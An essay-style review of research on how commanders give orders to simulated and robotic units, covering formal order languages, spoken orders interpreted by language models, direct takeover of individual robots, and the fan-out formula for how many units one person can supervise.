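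The timing of tasks also has to be explicit. A formal order can specify that one task must end before another starts, that the second starts the moment the first ends, or that the two overlap. Prohibitions such as "do not cross phase line alpha" must also be explicit tasks, or the machine may not handle them at all.

This precision lets different systems exchange the same order without a person retyping it, and reveals any missing location before the mission starts. It also makes the order more work to write. Tolk and colleagues discuss the condition that supplies are sufficient for an attack. The fuel needed depends on the terrain, the weather and the kind of operation, and the ammunition needed depends partly on the enemy. A commander can leave that judgement to a human supply officer, but a formal order needs a threshold or a method of calculating one.

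Reports from the units can be vague for good reasons. Tolk and colleagues give the example of a report of approximately 10 to 12 soldiers, likely hostile, near a bridgehead. A formal language has to record that uncertainty exactly. If it has only a field for a number and a field for a side, someone will enter eleven enemies, and the commander will not see that both the number and the side were uncertain.

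Choosing the level of detail is also difficult because it depends on who receives the order. A subordinate who can plan needs only the name of a task, while a robot without planning software may need every action broken down into steps it can execute. Tolk and colleagues want one language that works for both.

Two simulations can carry out the same clear order to attack differently, because each has its own rules for movement and combat. Tolk and colleagues conclude that the language used to write orders cannot control how the receiving system carries out a plan. They propose sending the plan with a decision matrix, a table that specifies what a unit should do if an anticipated event happens during a certain task. For example, if a unit is answering one call for artillery fire and a second comes in, it should compare their priorities and answer the more important one.

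The current standard for such exchanges is C2SIM, which dates from 2020. *C2SIM in nutshell*, a guide from the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains that the standard covers the information that systems exchange and leaves builders to decide how to transmit it and how to design each system. TNO has also built a server, described in *C2SIM-SERVER*, that passes orders, requests and reports between command systems, simulations and robots. A commander's software could thus send an order in the same format to a simulated platoon or a real robot, though how each responded would depend on its own software.

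### What every order leaves out

A commander cannot list everything an order involves, however she states it. Miller (2014) observes in *Trust and Delegation* that instructions covering every contingency would amount to programming, and delegation would save no effort. His example is the Hail Mary, a football play in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can carry it out in endless ways, but nobody has to tell them not to shoot their opponents, because they share the rules of football and of society.

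Miller calls this shared background a "backplane". It lets the supervisor keep orders short and helps the subordinate when a plan breaks down. For example, a quarterback who can't get the pass away may abandon the Hail Mary and run with the ball, because he knows without being told that the aim is to gain ground.

Armies try to put the most important part of this background into words as a commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for and what situation it should bring about. Straight's *Commander's Intent* traces the idea to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who did not believe he could predict a battle beyond first contact with the enemy. Moltke told his subordinates what to do and why, and left the method to them. According to the Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, a subordinate in battle who realises that his assigned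 mission will achieve nothing, or will lead to disaster, uses the intent to work out what to do instead.

A task model like Playbook's covers much less. It contains methods that people agreed on in advance, but a subordinate most needs to know the commander's intent when those methods no longer fit. Suppose the three drones find that the bridge has collapsed. Their goal was to find out whether it can carry the convoy, so they report that it can't and fly home. A human scout who knew why the commander had asked would probably look for another crossing before returning.

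The designers could add "find a crossing for the convoy" to the task model as a higher goal, and the planner could then send the drones to look for one. That would solve this case, but the convoy has its own reason for crossing, perhaps to bring medicine to a town. If a second convoy has already reached the town, the search is pointless. An officer who knows the wider operation can infer such reasons even if nobody has listed them. He may misread his commander's intent, but he can notice when an order no longer makes sense. Software can detect this only if it represents the order's purpose and has a way to check the order against it.

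Miller does not make the subordinate responsible for catching a supervisor's mistakes, though he thinks it helpful when a subordinate does. This is a lower standard than the Marine Corps Association article sets for a human officer, and a realistic one for the machines Miller had in mind. The commander must therefore notice when her order no longer serves its purpose, even if only the drones are near the bridge.

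Some background knowledge is easier to build in. Miller points to drones that return to a set point when they lose the control signal, or raise an alert when they have just enough fuel to get home. He would connect these defaults more closely with orders, so that the software warns the commander before she starts a play that would use up the fuel reserve. If an order is likely to destroy a subordinate, he would also have the subordinate ask for confirmation.

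However, defaults can conflict with orders. Suppose one of the three drones loses its signal on the far side of the village that the commander told it to avoid. By default it flies straight back to base, which takes it over the village. Without a signal, it can't report the conflict or ask which instruction takes priority.

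## Orders in ordinary language

A commander who uses a play, a map sketch or an order language has to put her order in a form the software already handles. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can do much of this conversion for her. She says or types what she wants, and the model turns it into a task, a goal or a plan that other software can carry out.

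This takes several steps, and a mistake at any step can change the order. Suppose a captain standing outside a school in a simulated town tells a platoon to "clear the second floor". The errors in this table are invented, but several resemble those from published tests.

| Step | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the speech | The software writes "clear the second floor" | It writes "clear the second door" |
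| Identify the task | It selects the task of searching rooms for enemies | It selects the task of leaving the area |
| Match words to the map | It finds the second floor of the school | It picks the floor above, because a British programmer labelled the floors |
| Fill in missing details | It chooses a squad and a staircase | It chooses the squad that is covering the street |
| Produce a behaviour | It lists the movements for every room | It leaves out a room that has no label |
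| Confirm | It repeats the building, the floor and the squad | It answers "Copy that", which reveals none of the errors above |
| Act | The squad goes upstairs and searches | Another squad has gone up in the meantime, and the two shoot at each other |

### How software interprets an order

In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) tested the early steps with spoken orders for drones. They used computer-generated voices in 11 accents, with and without background noise. No human operator took part and no drones flew. The speech recogniser often transcribed "drone two" as "drone too" and "red" as "read", and it once transcribed "Drone four, zoom" as "Drone person".

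A small language model then corrected the text. It had a list of valid commands and drones, and instructions to expect a number after the word "drone", so it could change "too" back to "two". This raised the share of orders with both the action and the drone right from 51% to 70% in clean audio, and from 42% to 63% in noisy audio. The researchers had deliberately made the test harder, for instance by leaving the drone's name out of some orders, but an error rate of 30% in clean audio is still high.

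Even with perfect transcription, some orders would have remained ambiguous. An operator who says "stop what you are doing" may want the drone to suspend its task and hover, or to abort the mission and return, and the model had trouble telling which was meant.

Matching words to places is easier in a game than in a real town, because the game already has a record of every object. *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that takes spoken orders, such as "clear the second floor", for computer-controlled companions in the shooter game Arena Breakout: Infinite. The system compares the player's description with the labels of objects in the scene, and with pictures of them if the labels don't match well enough. It then ranks the candidates by their distance and direction from the player. If the player mentions a box near a sofa in a motel, the system finds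 the motel first, then the sofa, then the box. It can't find "the second window from the left", because it doesn't represent how the windows are arranged.

For complicated orders, a language model fills in the details by writing a short program out of ready-made functions such as moving, attacking and opening a door. For the second floor, the program might send the companion to each room in turn and have it attack any enemy there. A behaviour tree, a branching set of rules for choosing the next action, carries out each function. The companion can do only what these functions allow, so it has to refuse when a player asks it to help with a countdown, which has no function.

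Ameri and colleagues use a confidence score between 0 and 1 to decide when the software should check with the operator. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.85, for example, the software carries out an order that scores 0.85 or more, asks for confirmation if the score is between 0.5 and 0.85, and asks the operator to repeat anything lower. Correcting a misheard word takes at least 0.1 off the score, so an order that starts at 0.9 would drop to 0.8 and need confirmation. An order to abort always needs confirmation.

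The confidence score is the model's own estimate, so a misreading with a high score can still get through. In the tests, having the model correct the text reduced the rate of wrongly executed critical commands, such as an unintended landing, from 0.32 to 0.07 in clean audio and from 0.41 to 0.15 in noise. The goal was a rate close to zero. An operator asked to confirm these commands would presumably have caught some of the errors, but the tests did not include one.

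### F.A.C.U.L.: spoken orders in a shooter game

F.A.C.U.L. also checks confidence, but it sends doubtful orders to a larger model instead of back to the player. A small, fast model interprets every order first. In training, the developers rewarded this model for spreading its probability evenly over the possible tasks when an order was outside its repertoire. With four possible tasks, for example, each would get 25%, which is low enough to send the order to the larger model.

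Wei and colleagues tested this on 2,550 orders players had given during real games. The small model handled 2,148 of them and passed the other 402 to the larger model. Together the two models interpreted 88.6% correctly, compared with 74.9% for the small model alone and 90.8% for the larger one alone. When the system also had to match objects, it got 87.2% right and took about 0.6 seconds per order.

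A version that sent every order to the larger model got 89.2% right and was just as fast, so the confidence check doesn't save the player any time. It does let the company's servers handle more than four times as many orders per second, which matters for a game with many players. A commander with a few platoons and her own computer would probably do better without the small model.

About one order in eight still went wrong. The companion typically acknowledges an order with a phrase like "Copy that" or "Roger that", so the player may discover a mistake only by watching what the companion does.

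In the human study, 24 regular players compared F.A.C.U.L. with playing alone, playing with random human teammates and using a command wheel, a circular menu of fixed orders such as "attack" and "retreat". Players favoured F.A.C.U.L. for interaction, accuracy and efficient collaboration. They rated F.A.C.U.L. and human teammates the most enjoyable and the most helpful for winning. The command wheel came last on most questions.

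These were opinions, and the researchers had picked players who had already used F.A.C.U.L. Most of the developers work for Tencent, which publishes the game. The study doesn't report whether players won more often with spoken orders, or how often each method produced the right action. It seems odd that players found the wheel less accurate, since a button marked "retreat" is hard to misinterpret, but they may have meant that the wheel had no button for what they wanted.

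### Adaptive Command: discussing strategy with a model

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Command*, used language for larger decisions. Their system helps a person play StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, and has five components:

- a processor that condenses the state of the game into a summary
- a language model that advises on strategy
- a behaviour tree that plays the chosen strategy
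- a voice interface through which the player and the model talk
- a mechanism that adjusts the behaviour tree during the game.

In one example, the player asks the model for "a sky army style". The model recommends two kinds of flying unit, and the system changes the behaviour tree once the player approves. The player can still control units directly with the mouse and keyboard. He therefore approves each change of strategy (in the loop) and supervises the many actions that follow from it (on the loop).

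Twelve people took part in the study, four at each of three skill levels. Each played three games with the system and three without it, against the game's built-in opponent at its "Very Hard" setting. The players rated how helpful the system was, and the research team rated how well it followed instructions, both on a scale of 1 to 5. The numbers of wins in this table are calculated from the percentages Ma and colleagues report.

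| Players | Wins without the system | Wins with the system | Helpfulness | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Intermediate | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Expert | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The novices improved a lot, but there were only four of them. The system also gave them a behaviour tree with ready-made strategies as well as a model to talk to, so their improvement doesn't show that language helped. A novice who could choose the same strategies from a menu might have won just as often. Ma and colleagues also conclude that the system reduced players' mental load, but they report no measurement of it.

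The experts won every game anyway, so their win rate could not improve. The system's low scores for following their instructions are more informative. Ma and colleagues suggest that the experts' strategies and instructions were too sophisticated for the system. If so, a real company commander might have the same trouble with it.

### Two human studies from 2026

Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026), in *What Can I Do for You*, compared several ways of working with one simulated companion in a virtual-reality puzzle game about pushing coloured stones onto matching circles. Each of the 24 participants tried four conditions: playing alone, giving the companion spoken commands, agreeing a strategy with it through discussion, and watching it solve the puzzle by itself.

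Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 7.2 for playing alone, 5.6 for commands, 5.1 for discussion and 3.7 for watching. The difference between commands and discussion was not statistically significant. Discussion relieved players of some of the planning, but the companion took 3 to 5 seconds to respond, compared with 1 to 3 seconds for a command. One participant said he could have finished the game in the time the discussion took.

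Eleven players liked discussion best, ten preferred commands, three preferred to play alone and nobody chose watching. This makes sense for a puzzle, where doing the work is the fun, but a captain would presumably be happy to watch a platoon clear a school without help. The puzzle did reproduce one military problem, when the companion moved a stone into the path of a player who was pushing another stone.

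In *IF:CARGO*, Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether people could predict what their orders would do. In their puzzle game, 24 players gave simulated robots plain-language rules, each with a condition and an action. A language model translated the rules into a fixed format, and the game executed them the same way every time.

After each level, players rated how predictable and controllable the robots were, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.5 on the opening level and 4.7 on the first level with several robots, where almost everyone succeeded at the first attempt. On the next level, which also had several robots, the rating fell to 3.4 and players needed four attempts on average. Having more than one robot was therefore not enough to make them unpredictable. Hsu and colleagues could not separate the difficulty of the puzzle from problems with the translation, and they had no other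 interface for comparison.

When a robot did something unexpected, 58% of IF:CARGO players said they first checked the logic of their own instructions. The developers of Full Spectrum Command had worried that players would blame the AI for their own bad orders. IF:CARGO players may have been more willing to question their own instructions because they could change a rule and try again at once.

### Requests that a planner cannot represent

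Other studies test the models without a human commander. They can show how often a translation is right, but not whether a commander would notice a wrong one. A study with human participants may not show this either. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robots judged clips of drones carrying out tasks, but did not command the drones.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested whether models recognise requests they can't translate into PDDL, a formal language for planning software. A PDDL domain defines the types of object that can exist, the facts that can be true of them and the actions that can change those facts. A goal is a condition that must be true at the end. "Clear the second floor" could become the condition that no enemy is on the second floor, provided the domain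 includes floors and enemies.

The researchers collected 90 requests for testing, mostly from video games. Half could be translated and half could not. These are some of the requests that could not:

- Destroying the enemy's base within 30 minutes fails because this form of planning has no clock.
- Hiding under a staircase fails because the domain for that game covers weapons, ammunition and health but has no staircases.
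- Building an army of five tanks fails because "tank" is ambiguous.

Six models from 2025 each had to turn requests into formal goals or explain why they couldn't. All six got between 92% and 96% right. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest and took 5.5 seconds on average, while GPT-4.1 was the fastest at 1.6 seconds but scored lowest. Each model produced a formal goal for two to four of the 45 untranslatable requests. This happened much more often before the prompt included examples of why a request might be impossible to express.

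The worst errors for a commander are those in which the model drops part of an order without warning her. If the model wrongly rejects an order, it only delays her a little. But if she orders a base destroyed within 30 minutes and the model drops the time limit, the planner may produce a good plan that takes an hour, and she has no warning that the deadline was left out.

### HIVE: one instruction for up to 2,000 units

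*Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024) presents HIVE, a strategy game in which a player commands up to 2,000 simulated soldiers by talking to a language model. The player might ask for archers and spearmen on every bridge. The model then divides the soldiers into groups and gives each group a destination and one of five ready-made behaviour trees. Each soldier chooses his own actions based on what he can see nearby.

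HIVE is designed for a human player, but the scores come from instructions the researchers wrote in advance. They gave nine models the same fifty instructions, with ten versions of an instruction for each of five tests. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won 19 times. Changing a single word could produce a very different plan. A newer version of Sonnet, released just before the article was published, won 26 times, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

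Two of the tests use the same map and objective, but one instruction refers to markers placed on the map and the other describes the route in words. The soldiers have to cross a guarded bridge and reach the opposite corner, using the forests as cover. Sonnet succeeded nine times out of ten with markers and four times with words. Gemini 2.0 succeeded ten times with markers and twice with words. A captain can avoid many misunderstandings by saying "clear this floor" and clicking on it.

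The models also needed human guidance. When the researchers told them to find their own strategies, Sonnet failed to win two of the scenarios it had won with instructions, and GPT-4o failed to win one.

### Keeping units active while a model is thinking

The HIVE models typically took 4 to 12 seconds to produce a plan, and the average plan took 10 to 20 seconds to carry out. Anne and colleagues therefore allowed one plan per game. A commander in this setup can't send a fragmentary order (frago), because the battle may be over before the model finishes interpreting it.

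*STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this delay by dividing the work among three language-model agents in the strategy game Red Alert. A strategic agent sets priorities, such as building up the economy or preparing an attack. A logistics agent handles construction and production, and a tactical agent moves the combat units. Each works at its own pace, so the other two can continue under the previous directive and respond to current events while the strategic agent considers a change. In 2003, Full Spectrum Command similarly ran its slower Command AI in a separate thread from the soldiers' reflexes.

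In STRATA, the strategic agent gives the orders instead of a human commander. A fourth agent reviews each match and writes advice for later ones. After 80 practice matches, this advice raised the system's wins from three out of ten to ten out of ten. Both sets of ten used the three-agent design on the same map, so the result shows that the advice helped but doesn't show whether dividing the work did. A human could presumably replace the strategic agent and send the same kind of directive, but Tian and colleagues did not test this.

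Delay matters more when a unit could hurt someone. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, measured typical delays of about 4 to 6 seconds per command for three commercial models under normal operation. It recommends that separate, predictable software on the robot handle anything urgent. An operator should therefore be able to stop a unit with a button instead of an order in ordinary language.

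### Language compared with buttons and plays

Pressing a button is the fastest way to give an order that has one. Language can be faster for complicated orders, since "clear the second floor, but leave one squad at the back door" takes a few seconds to say and might take several menus to enter. None of the studies above timed commanders giving the same orders to the same units both ways, so it is unknown how complicated an order must be before language is faster.

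A commander can also make a much wider range of requests in ordinary language, but the units can still do only what their software supports. A menu shows her which orders are available. With language she has to find out by asking, and she depends on the model to indicate when the units can't do something. She may also give an order by accident. If a F.A.C.U.L. player remarks that something isn't right about a door, the companion goes to check it, which is unhelpful if the player meant the remark as a warning to stay away.

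Plays are more predictable than orders in ordinary language. A commander who has ordered "patrol border" twenty times has a good idea of what will happen the next time. With language, she may phrase the order differently each time and get a different plan, as happened in HIVE. Some researchers are trying to make the results easier to anticipate. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one instruction into a mission for up to five drones and estimates how long it will take, using a simple formula based on simulated missions. No human operators have tested whether this helps.

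Combining the two is probably the most promising design. The captain could say "clear the second floor", and the model could select a play, highlight the floor on his map and show which squad it has chosen. He would then approve the play or correct it. Hsu and colleagues recommend a similar preview of translated rules. Previewing the play would expose most of the errors in the table at the start of this section, though not the second squad that goes upstairs after the captain has approved the order. He would also need time to read the preview, which is much harder to spare once the shooting has started than before an assault.

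## Taking direct control of individual units

The captain in Full Spectrum Command can give a platoon a new task, but he can't move a soldier who has stopped in the wrong doorway. Other systems, simulated and real, let a commander take over one unit. She might do this because the unit is stuck, or because its software is working badly and no available order would correct the problem. Depending on the system, she then steers the unit or sets waypoints for it. Meanwhile, she remains responsible for all her other units.

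### From noticing a problem to handing the unit back

*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) describes a planned simulated mission in which one operator has two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter, and has to make a street safe for an approaching convoy. One robot clears a mined car while the other covers it and can shoot at enemies autonomously. The operator takes over if the robots' driving, mine clearing or shooting gets bad enough to delay the mission or make it fail. For example, if the covering robot is shooting poorly, she can move it closer to the enemy.

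To do that, she has to notice the poor shooting. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles and divided the work before an intervention into monitoring, detecting a problem, assessing it and deciding what to do. Software can help with detection at several levels. It might alert the operator to every reading outside its normal range and leave her to decide which matter, or pick out a few for her to approve or dismiss. At the highest level Cook and Smallman describe, the software decides which readings matter and she cannot review its choice. Higher levels demand less of her attention but make her rely more on the software to recognise a problem.

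The covering robot might not trigger an alert, because its engine, battery and radio could be working perfectly while it missed every shot. The screen therefore has to show both the vehicle's condition and how well the task is going. Cook and Smallman expect future supervisors to spend more time on goals and tasks, and less on individual vehicles and sensors.

Some units can call for help. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulated ground vehicle that stops at obstacles and calls the operator. She has to plan a way round if the obstacle blocks the route, but only has to tell the vehicle to carry on if it can drive over it. This works for problems the vehicle can detect, and it may not detect that it is shooting poorly. The vehicle also has to wait for her answer, which could take a while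 if she is busy with another unit.

An operator can easily select the wrong robot when two look alike. At Freedy and colleagues' control station, the right-hand monitor shows a map with the robots' positions, the middle one shows their tasks and the left one shows their video. If the operator picks the mine-clearing robot by mistake and sends it towards the enemy, she interrupts the task that the whole mission depends on. Marking the selected robot the same way on every monitor, with its name and current task, would help her catch the mistake.

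When an operator takes over the driving of a mine-clearing robot, the robot has to suspend its task so that its software doesn't work against her commands. It is less obvious whether its automatic shooting should stop too. If taking over the driving also turns off the shooting, the robot loses its protection without anyone having decided that it should. If the shooting stays on, the robot may open fire while she is concentrating on the road. Either could be the right design, but she needs to see which functions she has taken over and which the software still controls.

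If the operator sets a waypoint, she can turn back to the other units while the robot drives there. Steering with the joystick requires her to watch the video, so she may not see what happens to the helicopter and the mine-clearing robot as they continue their own tasks. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that people often miss changes on a display when their attention is elsewhere. The radio link can also fail during the takeover. A robot driving to a waypoint could still get there, but one she was steering would have no order to follow unless its designers had given it a default action.

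More trouble can come when she hands the robot back. If it resumes its old plan, it may return to the firing position she moved it from. By then the mine-clearing robot may have finished with the car and moved on, so the covering robot would be protecting an empty stretch of road. Even if the planner makes a new plan, it could choose the old position again, because it has no record of why she moved the robot. She could prevent this by making the new position part of the order, if the planner keeps whatever the commander specifies, as Playbook's does. A preview of the robot's next moves would let her check them before she releases it. If she forgets to hand it back, it stays where she left it until somebody notices.

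### Who decides when control changes hands

In this example the operator decides when to take over, but software can also make that decision. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which people supervised a simulated drone and a simulated ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, the software took over identifying the drone's targets if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. In another, it took over regardless of how the person was doing, and in a third, it never took over.

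After the software took over, people noticed more changes than those who did everything themselves, and they noticed the most when the takeover depended on their performance. They also rated their workload lower with the software's help.

However, measuring someone's performance takes between tens of seconds and many minutes, so in a real fight the help could come too late. The operator may also find it hard to predict when the software will take over a task. If she decides when it does so, the system is more predictable but she has more work. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore recommend that such systems at first require her permission before taking over a task, or announce the change and let her stop it. They make an exception for specific responses that protect the crew.

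### One supervisor for a team of real robots

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, teams sent real robots into unfamiliar tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to explore them and find hidden objects. Only one person on each team could command the robots, and only those in radio contact. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory entered a team called CoSTAR, which usually ran four to six ground robots at a time.

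*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface based on ideas from strategy games such as StarCraft and Age of Empires, in which players have to switch quickly between the whole map and single units. Each robot had more than 30 sensors and status indicators, too many for one person to follow across a team. The screen therefore showed a colour and a short description of each robot's state, with the most urgent problem taking priority. If a robot fell over, ran low on battery or needed help, its indicator flashed red. The supervisor could click on the robot's card to jump to it on a 3D map, and use another shortcut to return to the overview.

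CoSTAR's supervisor controlled robots directly by setting waypoints. As the robots explored, they built up a trail of points they could travel between safely. The supervisor clicked on one of these points and chose a robot from a menu to send there. The robot didn't have to be in view, whereas strategy games usually make the player find a unit on the map and select it first.

An assistant program called Copilot scheduled the tasks for setting up and launching the robots. If a task failed, Copilot retried it several times before passing the problem to the supervisor. It made a new plan about every 1.5 seconds, and whenever a task ran late or the supervisor changed strategy. A robot that the supervisor had just restarted would therefore get a current schedule instead of resuming an old one. This addresses one problem with handing a unit back, although preparing a robot for launch is more predictable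 than exploring a cave.

In one of its three runs at the final event, CoSTAR sent in six robots in five and a half minutes. In the other two runs, the first three robots met the team's target of one a minute. In an earlier round, without Copilot or the new interface, launching each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes on average. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), a later account of the team's work, credits Copilot and the interface with the faster launches and with giving the supervisor more time to explore and search. They probably helped, but the team had also developed the rest of its system in the meantime, so the comparison can't isolate their effect. Kaufmann and colleagues left a structured assessment of the supervisor's workload for later.

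They did analyse screen recordings, which give an idea of where the supervisor's attention went. In two of the three runs, much of it went to checking reports of possible objects. The new screen had cut each check from about 90 seconds to 15, and the team used the time saved to check nearly six times as many reports. During the last run, the supervisor also went back to an older program for a while. Unlike the new screen, it showed the risk that each robot's software had assigned to the ground around it. A simplified display makes it easier to supervise several robots, but it may leave out information the supervisor needs to take control of one.

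### Plays, waypoints or both: the RoboFlag experiments

The CoSTAR runs can't show whether people get better results when they can step in. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested this with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. One person used a simple form of Playbook to direct up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, participants could order plays, set waypoints or do both, but nobody steered a robot.

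In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opponents would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised their success rate and shortened their missions. In the second experiment, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they rated their workload slightly higher.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces, with either four or eight robots on each side. Furukawa, who worked on the study, describes them in detail in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*. The interfaces differed in the kind of order available and in how many robots an order could cover. The plays were circle defence, circle offence and patrol border. A "superplay" combined several plays for a group of robots, with a choice of offence, defence or a mixture. The researchers classed an interface as flexible if the player could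 choose how many robots an order covered.

| Kind of order | One robot at a time | All robots together | Any number of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Restricted | Restricted | Flexible |
| Plays | Restricted | Not tested | Flexible |
| Superplays | Not tested | Restricted | Flexible |
| Free choice of all three | Not tested | Not tested | Flexible |

People performed better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. They also reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and a higher workload with only waypoints than with plays.

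The researchers suspected that flexibility takes effort. A player with a free choice has to decide what kind of order to give and which robots should receive it, and there is less time for these decisions with eight robots to look after. Furukawa tested the idea with a computer model of the player, running 1,000 one-minute games for each combination of interface and team size. The model's workload rose with eight robots and was high for the interface with the most choice, similar to the pattern in the participants' ratings.

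This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Furukawa built much of the result into the model. He assumed that decisions take longer when there are more options and that players would need to intervene more often with eight robots. For the flexible interfaces, he set the probability of an intervention with waypoints at 20% for four robots and 40% for eight, and with plays at 10% and 20%. When the model's workload came out too low for the interfaces where players ordered all the robots together, he raised the intervention probabilities for those interfaces and got a better match. The model shows that the explanation is consistent with the ratings, but it doesn't predict who would win, which is the measure on which the advantage disappeared.

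Another possible explanation is that the players with eight robots also faced eight opponents, so they had twice as many robots to watch on each side. The experiment can't show which increase mattered more. A commander who gained four robots without facing four more enemies might still benefit from a flexible interface.

### The time it takes to change strategy

People tend to respond more slowly when they switch tasks. For a commander, this switch cost is the extra time she needs when changing from one kind of order to another. Freedy and colleagues list long switching times among the possible drawbacks of interfaces that let a commander delegate.

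Suppose switching from a play to waypoints takes a commander five seconds longer than setting another waypoint. A robot moving at two metres a second would travel ten metres in that extra time. The delay would hardly matter on patrol, but it could matter a great deal if the robot were driving towards an ambush.

In a game like RoboFlag, plays could also slow down a change of strategy, because they let the player stop thinking about the robots for a while. The player then has to notice that the current play no longer suits the situation and pick another, whereas a player who sets waypoints is constantly choosing destinations anyway and only has to choose different ones.

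### When stepping in should help

According to the RoboFlag researchers, having both kinds of order helps because people step in where the automation is brittle, meaning it works in situations its designers expected and fails in others. Suppose all of a player's robots are patrolling the border when the opponents leave their flag unguarded. The robots would carry on patrolling, but the player could see the opening and send one of them to the flag by setting a waypoint there.

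The first experiment fits this explanation, since the advantage appeared when the opponents were unpredictable. A more direct test would compare good plays with poor ones. If the explanation is right, the option of setting waypoints should help less as the plays get better. None of these experiments made that comparison, and their plays, such as circling and patrolling, were so simple that a person could improve on them a lot. More capable software might leave much less to improve. For example, a program called RoboLeader surrounded moving targets with simulated robots more successfully when it did all the work than when people did some or all of it.

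The opponents were also scripted, so players could have learned their habits and used waypoints to exploit them, much as students learned to beat the scripted enemy in Full Spectrum Command. An adaptive opponent might have taken advantage of a player who was concentrating on one robot.

Freedy and colleagues, whose team included Parasuraman, call capture the flag a relatively simple task. They wanted tests in realistic missions, partly because they were concerned about workload. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also describe the evidence as preliminary and say much more work is needed to find out whether the benefits hold under stress. The case for steering is even weaker, because RoboFlag players could set a waypoint and look away. The small increase in their workload is probably less than the increase from driving one robot by joystick while supervising several others.

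### Full Spectrum Warrior: a squad leader who cannot steer his soldiers

The Institute for Creative Technologies left out nearly all direct control in Full Spectrum Warrior, its game for Microsoft's Xbox console. The player leads a simulated squad with two fire teams but has no weapon and can only give orders, which was very unusual for a military game. Korris explains in *Full Spectrum Warrior*, an account of the game's development, that the institute wanted to train decision-making and considered shooting and equipment failures a distraction.

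The main audience was the soldiers in a squad, not their leaders. Korris writes that playing the leader would give these soldiers more demanding decisions than their own job does and help them appreciate how a squad should carry out its drills. The player moves with his soldiers and can't fly around the map, so what he knows about the situation depends on where they go and what they see.

To move a fire team, the player places a cursor on the ground. The game chooses a formation to suit the spot, such as one for a corner or a doorway, and the cursor shows where the team will go and how it will line up. The player then presses a button to confirm the order, or holds it down to make the soldiers advance in pairs that cover each other. Another button switches to the other fire team.

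The player can also "nudge" a single soldier, because real squad leaders often push their soldiers into position. A nudge moves the soldier a few inches, turns him or changes the area he covers. The institute did not give the player more control because it thought moving soldiers around like chess pieces would be unrealistic. Nudging takes some of the player's attention away from the squad, because the view switches to a close-up of the selected soldier.

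If a fire team has stopped in a bad place, moving it a few inches will rarely get it out of trouble, so the player has to think of a better order. That suits a game meant to teach decision-making. But it gives the player little practice at judging when helping one unit is worth losing sight of the others, as the supervisor of CoSTAR's robots had to do.

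## How many units one person can direct

While a commander deals with one unit, her others must work without her, so the number she can direct depends mainly on two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a unit keeps working acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a human needs to bring a unit back to acceptable performance. Together they give the fan-out, the number of units one person can direct effectively at once.

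### Deriving the fan-out formula

Suppose a simulated robot can patrol for 40 seconds before it needs a new order, and the commander takes 8 seconds to give it one. When she has finished with one robot, she has 40 seconds to spend on others. Five orders of 8 seconds fit into that time, so she can deal with five more robots and get back to the original one just as it needs her. That makes six:

*fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 40/8 + 1 = 6*

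With a seventh robot, she would get back to each one 8 seconds late, and every robot would spend part of each round below the standard she had set.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) derives the formula from a timeline like this one. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) derives it from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. In this example, each robot takes up 8 of every 48 seconds, or one sixth, so six robots take up all of the person's time. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort" because most of the work is thinking, and an observer can't tell whether a person is thinking about a robot or daydreaming.

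A robot that the commander steers has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one. To direct more than one robot, she needs robots that can work alone for longer or orders that take less time to give. Improving one can make the other worse. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but takes its orders in formal logic. Writing those orders could take so long that the commander has less free time than before. A designer can also lengthen the neglect time by making the robot slower, but this doesn't help if the aim is to reach a target quickly.

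Neglect time also depends on the level of performance the commander will accept. A robot that must stay close to its best needs attention sooner than one that only has to keep moving, so a higher standard lowers fan-out.

Six robots would keep the commander busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four robots would keep the commander busy for 32 of every 48 seconds, or 67% of the time, and five would raise that to 83%. On that evidence, four is a more realistic number than six.

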